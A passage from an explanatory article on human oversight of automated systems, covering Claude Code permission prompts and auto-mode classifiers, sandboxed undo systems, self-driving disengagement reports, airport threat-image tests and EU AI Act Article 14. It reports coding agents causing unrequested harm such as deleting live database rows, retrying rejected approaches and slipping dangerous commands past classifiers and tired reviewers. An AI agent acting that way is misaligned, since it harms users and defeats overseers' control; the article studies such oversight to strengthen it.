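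Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. The agent had caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

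### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they read the prompts, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9 percent.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They evidently pay attention to plans, but this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Someone who rejects a plan often just wants a different result, like the Porsche drivers who corrected their cars' speed. Users also see the plan when changing direction takes little effort, and it describes the work in terms they care about.

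Users' efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. A design that asks users to approve every action may therefore leave many of them with no checks.

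### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, before auto mode existed, show how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

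Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, by contrast, says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still go uninterrupted.

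Some of the rise in interruptions could occur even if users don't monitor the agent any better. Users who approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they turn approvals off, they can only stop it by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each command. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

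If experienced users focused their oversight better on danger, many of their interruptions should be responses to it. In Anthropic's data, which cover users of all levels, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Sixty-five percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command.

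The survey suggests that developers are not keeping close control where the stakes are high, as better-aimed oversight would require. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. This difference remained after adjustment for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more quickly.

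On this evidence, experienced users probably get better at steering the agent's work, while their checks for dangerous actions stay the same or get worse. The usage data can't show whether this is true because they don't count harmful actions that nobody stopped.

The data don't support the idea that beginners over-react. Beginners approve more commands by hand, but the default settings require this, and approving a command isn't an intervention. When they can interrupt, they do so less often than experienced users. Testing whether beginners over-react more would require comparing how often they and experienced users refuse harmless commands.

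### Careful readers who miss the problem

Wu, Wermke and colleagues also asked whether people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest. That difference could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes approved some sensitive actions less readily. All these figures are self-reported.

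*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how well programmers catch defects in a coding agent's work. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a defect that passed the check. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

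A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a good supervisor needs to know the work, and that using agents every day doesn't teach people to catch the agents' mistakes.

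The share of hidden defects fixed also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants saw their first results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but such feedback is easy to provide.

A clearer display may not help as much as designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement in accuracy.

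*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. When the code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, the same shortcut that failed in the laboratory.

### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often, covering more work each time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a method for choosing when agents doing multi-step tasks should ask users to confirm the work so far. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early, since users could catch it before the agent built on it.

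Approval of a plan covers only what the plan describes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do. Software would reduce this risk if it compared each action with the approved plan and requested approval again when the agent departed from it.

Users can also decide in advance by writing rules, but this worked badly in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The first group blocked about 60 percent of the unwanted actions, the AI model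 about 54 percent, and the group with rules only about 40 percent.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more of these actions than the group without rules, but it does show that an "ask" rule postpones the hard decision.

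People who approved each action did far better here than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because more than a third of the actions were unwanted. People catch more of what they see often, as in Wolfe's searches for tools. It may also have helped that the actions appeared in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to read commands.

### Automatic screening with a person behind it

Auto mode makes most approval decisions for the user. It allows actions that only read or search, and edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the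 software asks the user.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on three types of plan in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Gomes and McPeak describe a similar system at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool. They give the same reason for it, that people stop reading repeated prompts.

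The user no longer sees the commands that the classifier wrongly allows. In the August study this would have mattered little, because testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands. It would matter more to a developer who reads every prompt, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for such a person. The prompts that still reach the user are also harder to judge, because they arrive after the agent has worked alone for some time. The operators Bainbridge described faced the same problem when they had to take over a process they had not been following. The software should therefore show what the agent has done so far and why the classifier flagged the command.

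An agent can also stop and ask the user when it is unsure. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. A user can answer such questions better than a classifier can. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57 percent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But like a robotaxi, an agent won't ask about something it has confidently misjudged, so its questions can't replace independent screening.

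### Undo, and what it can't reach

If a user can reverse an agent's mistake, failing to stop it does less harm, so the best threshold for intervening is higher and the agent can do more without asking. But undo works only if someone notices the damage, and the laboratory experiment suggests that people often don't.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that checks a command's effects for damage before accepting them. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and gives an AI approver a short report of what changed. If the approver objects, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

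Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a program that damaged files, and on 102 matching tasks in which the program was safe. It left damage in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1 percent of the safe ones. Auto mode, run with a different company's model as the classifier, left damage in 63 percent of the dangerous tasks. When Caper's approver decided without the report of effects, it blocked 62 percent of the safe tasks, so seeing the effects improved its sensitivity. The approver typically took about three seconds to decide.

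Another system in the comparison let each command take effect, showed the agent what had changed, and relied on the agent to undo any damage. Damage remained in 35 percent of the dangerous tasks, mostly because the agent never tried to undo it. Automatic undo also works only inside the workspace. Restoring a saved copy cannot retrieve a password that has already been sent to someone else, so the system has to hold anything that would leave the workspace until a person or an automated check approves it.

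### Keeping people for what can't be undone

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, a person who reviews only those gets 8 requests per 1,000 actions, which leaves time to read each one and ask a colleague about the most serious. People would probably do better with 8 serious requests than with 1,000 mostly trivial ones, but none of these studies tested this. An employer can test it by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among the real ones.

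*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that the approval prompt itself show what will change and whether anyone can reverse it. The paper advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired. It also recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one command or the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't retry a rejected approach in a slightly different form.

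Someone also has to list which actions are irreversible, and any that are left off by mistake will skip the human check without anyone noticing. Designers can shorten the list by making more actions reversible. An agent can move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or schedule a payment for the next morning so the user can cancel it overnight.

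## Testing whether the oversight works

An employer who keeps people to review irreversible actions still has to find out whether they would stop a bad one. Serious accidents are too rare to show this soon enough, so the employer has to learn it from ordinary interventions and deliberate tests.

### What to measure

An evaluator needs at least four measurements, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another.

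| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Misses | Dangerous situations with no intervention in time, as a share of all dangerous situations |
| Needless interventions | Harmless situations in which the supervisor stepped in, as a share of all harmless situations |
| Excessive interventions | The force the supervisor used, compared with the least that would have worked at that moment |
| Slow responses | The times within which 95 and 99 percent of supervisors responded |

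Whether an intervention was excessive depends on when the supervisor acted. The driver in the earlier example was 100 metres from an obstacle, where braking at 8 metres per second squared would be nearly twice as hard as necessary. With only 60 metres left, the same braking would be about right, and the driver's mistake would be acting late.

An analysis of response times should include people who never responded. If 3 drivers in 100 ignore a takeover request and the evaluator averages only the other 97, the result leaves out the drivers in most danger. Counting those three as slower than everyone else barely changes the median, but it shows that designers can't assume that 99 percent of drivers will take over at all.

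The evaluator should also break down each measurement by hours on shift and by experience. In the children's hospital described earlier, nurses' median response time more than doubled during a shift, which a single average would have hidden. Comparisons between newcomers and veterans can mislead if veterans get the night shifts, or if the people who stay for years were better from the start. Following the same people over time avoids the second problem.

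### What a low intervention rate means

A supervisor who rarely intervenes may be overseeing a very safe machine or may not be paying attention. In the earlier worked example, raising the supervisor's threshold from 2 to 3 cut interventions from about 235 to 18. If engineers instead reduce the number of dangerous situations from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, a supervisor with a threshold of 2 still intervenes about 228 times. The intervention rate in this example therefore depends far more on how reluctant the supervisor is to act than on how safe the machine is.

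A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good either, because people can override an algorithm often and make things worse. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes European and British guidance that treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result.

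### Replaying what would have happened

To judge whether an intervention was necessary, an evaluator has to estimate what the machine would have done without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles its cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators in the driver's seat.

After each disengagement, or switch from automated to manual driving, Waymo simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds. It gave its driving software the sensor recordings and the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the switch. Waymo used the software version that had been running at the time, because engineers had already used these incidents to improve later versions.

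Waymo next checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap doesn't prove that the two would have collided, because the other person might have reacted. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and drives on. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded driver behind, who had no reason to brake, runs into it. In such cases Waymo replaced the recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and ran the scene again. If the vehicles still touched, it estimated the risk of injury from the speed and angle of impact.

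The analysis also covered 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The total was 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated, so the operators had prevented or softened them. Fewer than 0.1 percent of disengagements led to a simulated contact.

Most disengagements had nothing to do with safety, so that last figure doesn't mean the operators were too quick to intervene. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind, often while the Waymo was standing still, and an operator could have done little to prevent that.

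The result of a replay can depend on small details of the model. Suppose the automated car would have braked hard with another car one second behind it, and both cars can brake equally hard. They collide if the driver behind takes more than one second to react. The operator's intervention would therefore be classed as needless if the modelled reaction time were 0.9 seconds, but necessary if it were 1.1 seconds. Waymo used models that give a single response to each situation. Running each scene with a realistic range of reaction times would give a probability of collision instead, though Schwall and colleagues point out that this is more complex. The simulated car also has to behave like the real one, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests to check, for example, that the two brake in the same way.

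Replaying interventions can't reveal misses, because a miss has no intervention to replay. To find misses, an evaluator can search recordings of uninterrupted driving for moments when the car came very close to something. With a coding agent, the evaluator can run a refused command in a disposable copy of the project and see what it would have damaged.

Waymo's analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because the company has since driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel and compares the crashes in those miles with human drivers' crash rates. The method is still useful wherever a person supervises the automation.

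### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report how many miles their self-driving test cars drive between disengagements. Journalists and investors ranked companies by these numbers for years, but the DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

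One reason is that companies count different things. California asks only about disengagements caused by a technical failure or another concern, and companies have to judge which ones qualify. The definition greatly affects the count. In Waymo's Phoenix analysis, 27 disengagements led to contact in simulation where there had been none on the road, and fewer than one in 1,000 disengagements led to any simulated contact. Waymo's operators there must therefore have switched to manual driving at least 27,000 times, or about once every 225 miles. In California that same year, Waymo reported 110 disengagements under the state's narrower definition, or about one every 13,000 miles. The roads differed too, but probably not enough to explain a gap of that size.

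Companies also test in different places, and the reports leave out private roads, other states, simulation, and any system below Level 3. Companies don't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which is required for commercial service. A company that moves its most reliable cars into commercial service may therefore appear to get worse.

The most serious problem is that the count rewards reluctance to intervene. In the worked example, the supervisor with the higher threshold would report one-thirteenth as many disengagements while missing more than twice as many dangers. A company could improve its ranking by telling its drivers to wait longer.

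In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that focus on other measurements (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies will report system failures, cars that get stuck, hard braking and miles driven. The February proposal defined hard braking as slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and losing at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Hard braking is harder to manipulate than a count of disengagements because a sensor can measure it. But the measurement doesn't distinguish a needless stop from one that saved a pedestrian, so someone still has to examine the scene.

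### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners by inserting X-ray images of weapons and explosives into the images of passengers' bags, because they can't wait for a real bomb to find out whether screeners would notice it. This method, called threat image projection, is the best-studied use of planted test events.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of these tests at a European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million events. The system used libraries of about 1,000 threat images, more than half of them bombs, and inserted an image at a random position in 2.9 percent of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was planted. If it was, the X-ray image reappeared without the threat and the screener checked the bag again.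 Otherwise, staff searched the bag.

The tests are also meant to improve detection, since people miss more of what they rarely see. The airport's screeners found a growing share of the planted threats over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had got better at finding threats or had just become familiar with the images.

In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79 percent of the items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find, because the planted images were easier to detect.

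A few dozen tests are too few to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. In the first half-year, a screener needed about 93 planted threat images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 images. By the last half-year, most screeners were finding nearly all the planted threats, so their scores differed less, and reaching 0.8 took 324 images. About four in five screeners hadn't seen that many. Replacing the easiest images would help, because nearly everyone finds the threats in them, whatever their skill.

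### Supervisors who spot the tests

Screeners sometimes recognise a planted threat because it looks artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is straight. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners search a sample of 600 images from an airport, with and without the planted threat.

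About one image in six had a visible flaw. Threats that were out of line with other items were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Without the alignment flaws, the airport's miss rate on planted threats would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Flaws were more common among loose items in trays (about 45 percent) than in bags (about 7 percent), so the airport could avoid many of them by choosing where to project the threats.

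This makes flawed images a minor problem at that airport, but they may be a larger one elsewhere. An employer who plants the same three fake commands in every coding session will soon be measuring how well people remember them. Screeners may also learn to look for tests instead of threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who presses the button and learns that there is no planted image may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. They recommend also keeping covert tests, which use real objects and cover hand searches.

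Planting threats also raises the base rate, which lowers the supervisor's best threshold. Take the supervisor in the worked example for whom a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention. Suppose an employer plants tests in another 3 percent of situations, and the supervisor treats failing one as seriously as missing a real danger. The supervisor's best threshold falls from 2.27 to about 1.1. The supervisor then catches nearly all 10 real dangers instead of about 8, but intervenes needlessly about 1,300 times instead of 117. The extra needless interventions outweigh the benefit of catching more real dangers.

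Real supervisors usually adjust less than this, and one who has stopped expecting danger may need the tests to become readier to intervene. But an employer who plants tests has to count needless interventions too. The airport's data didn't allow this, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. Some systems show complete prepared images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure false alarms. The tests also have to continue, because a miss rate measured while one bag in 34 contains a planted threat may not hold after the tests stop.

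A test must not create the danger it simulates. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, approving the fake command had no effect. Leaving a real obstacle on a motorway would be unsafe, so tests of drivers mostly have to use simulators and test tracks, where people expect something to happen.

### Three hundred tests without a miss

If a supervisor misses a share m of hazards, the chance of passing n independent tests without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for m. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − m is close to −m when m is small, this gives the rule of thumb used earlier:

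m ≈ 3/n

If a supervisor catches the hazard in each of 100 tests, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the supervisor's miss rate is below 3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 tests with no misses, 473 with one miss, or 628 with two. Even a supervisor who misses only one hazard in 1,000 has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one in 300 tests, and so of needing more tests.

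An operator who gets one test per shift and works 220 shifts a year would need more than 16 months to complete 300 tests, and their skill may have changed by then. Testing more often raises the base rate further. Airport screeners see an average of 345 planted images in half a year, which is enough, but they miss too many to show a miss rate below 1 percent. If a screener misses 10 percent of 345 images, their true miss rate on such images is probably between 7 and 13 percent.

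A fleet can complete 300 tests much sooner than one driver can. If 100 drivers take three tests each and nobody misses a hazard, the fleet's average miss rate is probably below 1 percent. This is weak evidence about any one driver, because someone who misses 63 percent of hazards still has a 5 percent chance of passing three tests. The tests also have to be spread across many drivers, because 300 tests of the same driver provide no information about the other 99.

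Breaking the results down by hours on shift and experience multiplies the number of tests needed. Four parts of a shift and three levels of experience make 12 groups, and showing a miss rate below 1 percent in each would take about 3,600 tests. An employer comparing two break schedules also needs many tests, about 430 under each, to have a good chance of detecting that the new schedule has cut the miss rate from 10 to 5 percent.

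The same arithmetic applies to slow responses and to crashes. If 300 drivers all take over within 15 seconds, probably fewer than 1 percent of similar drivers need longer. California's new rules require at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can test a car without one. Driving that far without a crash shows only that the car and driver together crash less than about once every 17,000 miles, whereas human drivers in the United States have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. The rules therefore also require a structured argument that the car is safe, based on more than mileage.

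### With and without the machine

A supervisor may pass tests only because the machine flags the hazards. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose testing people with their automated checker, people without it, and the checker alone. The test cases would be new and include both planted errors and error-free work.

If the person and the checker use independent evidence, the square of their combined sensitivity should equal the sum of the squares of their individual sensitivities. For example, a reviewer who alone catches 50 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean cases has a sensitivity of 1.64. A checker that catches 80 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate has a sensitivity of 2.5. Together they should reach √(1.64² + 2.5²), or about 3, and catch 91 percent of errors at that false-alarm rate. If they catch only 82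 percent, the reviewer is adding very little, perhaps because the reviewer defers to the checker or because both notice the same errors. The combined result will also fall somewhat short if the checker gives only a pass or fail. In Anthropic's study, the testers would have added almost nothing to what the classifier caught.

Testing people without the checker shows whether they could cope if it failed. Gan and Gan describe a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies to help them find growths that can turn into cancer. After the AI was introduced, the share of examinations without it in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. Nuclear regulators already test for this kind of loss. American reactor operators must pass an operating test every year, and those who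 work too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume.

These tests don't have to be very large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases gives a standard error of about 0.25 in sensitivity. That is precise enough to distinguish between reviewers with sensitivities of 1.6 and 3, but not to detect a slight decline from one month to the next.

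### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in education, asylum and criminal justice. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

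- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

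These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in asylum cases, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If a type of system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

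Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, which have their own safety laws. The amendment added machinery to that group. EU lawmakers intend to write corresponding requirements into those laws.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making the provider responsible for raising awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on how that organisation arranges the work. Awareness may not help much, since training and explicit instructions to check haven't eliminated the bias in experiments. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a regulator often can't know what the right decision would have been. Planted errors would partly solve this, since the evaluator knows the right answer in advance.

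Green raises a more fundamental objection, that governments require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. He argues that this makes flawed algorithms look safe and shifts blame to the staff who use them. London police officers checking facial recognition matches, for example, judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Green thinks governments should improve or stop using algorithms that need frequent correction.

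He was writing about earlier policies, and Article 14 requires more than many of them did. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that because the Act requires effective oversight, having a person in the process isn't enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly reads the Act as requiring someone who can override the system. But the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle and the testers who approved dangerous commands could all have overridden their systems.

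*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job. Article 14 mainly covers power and knowledge. It doesn't directly address an overseer who is exhausted or no longer cares. Adding a second overseer may not help. When researchers applied the framework from *Keeping an Eye on AI* to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

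Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require anyone to measure one. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn the article into technical requirements. If the final standard requires only training, instructions and a stop button, a company could comply without knowing whether its supervisors catch anything. Requiring planted tests with and without the supervisor as well would make the company show that the person helps.
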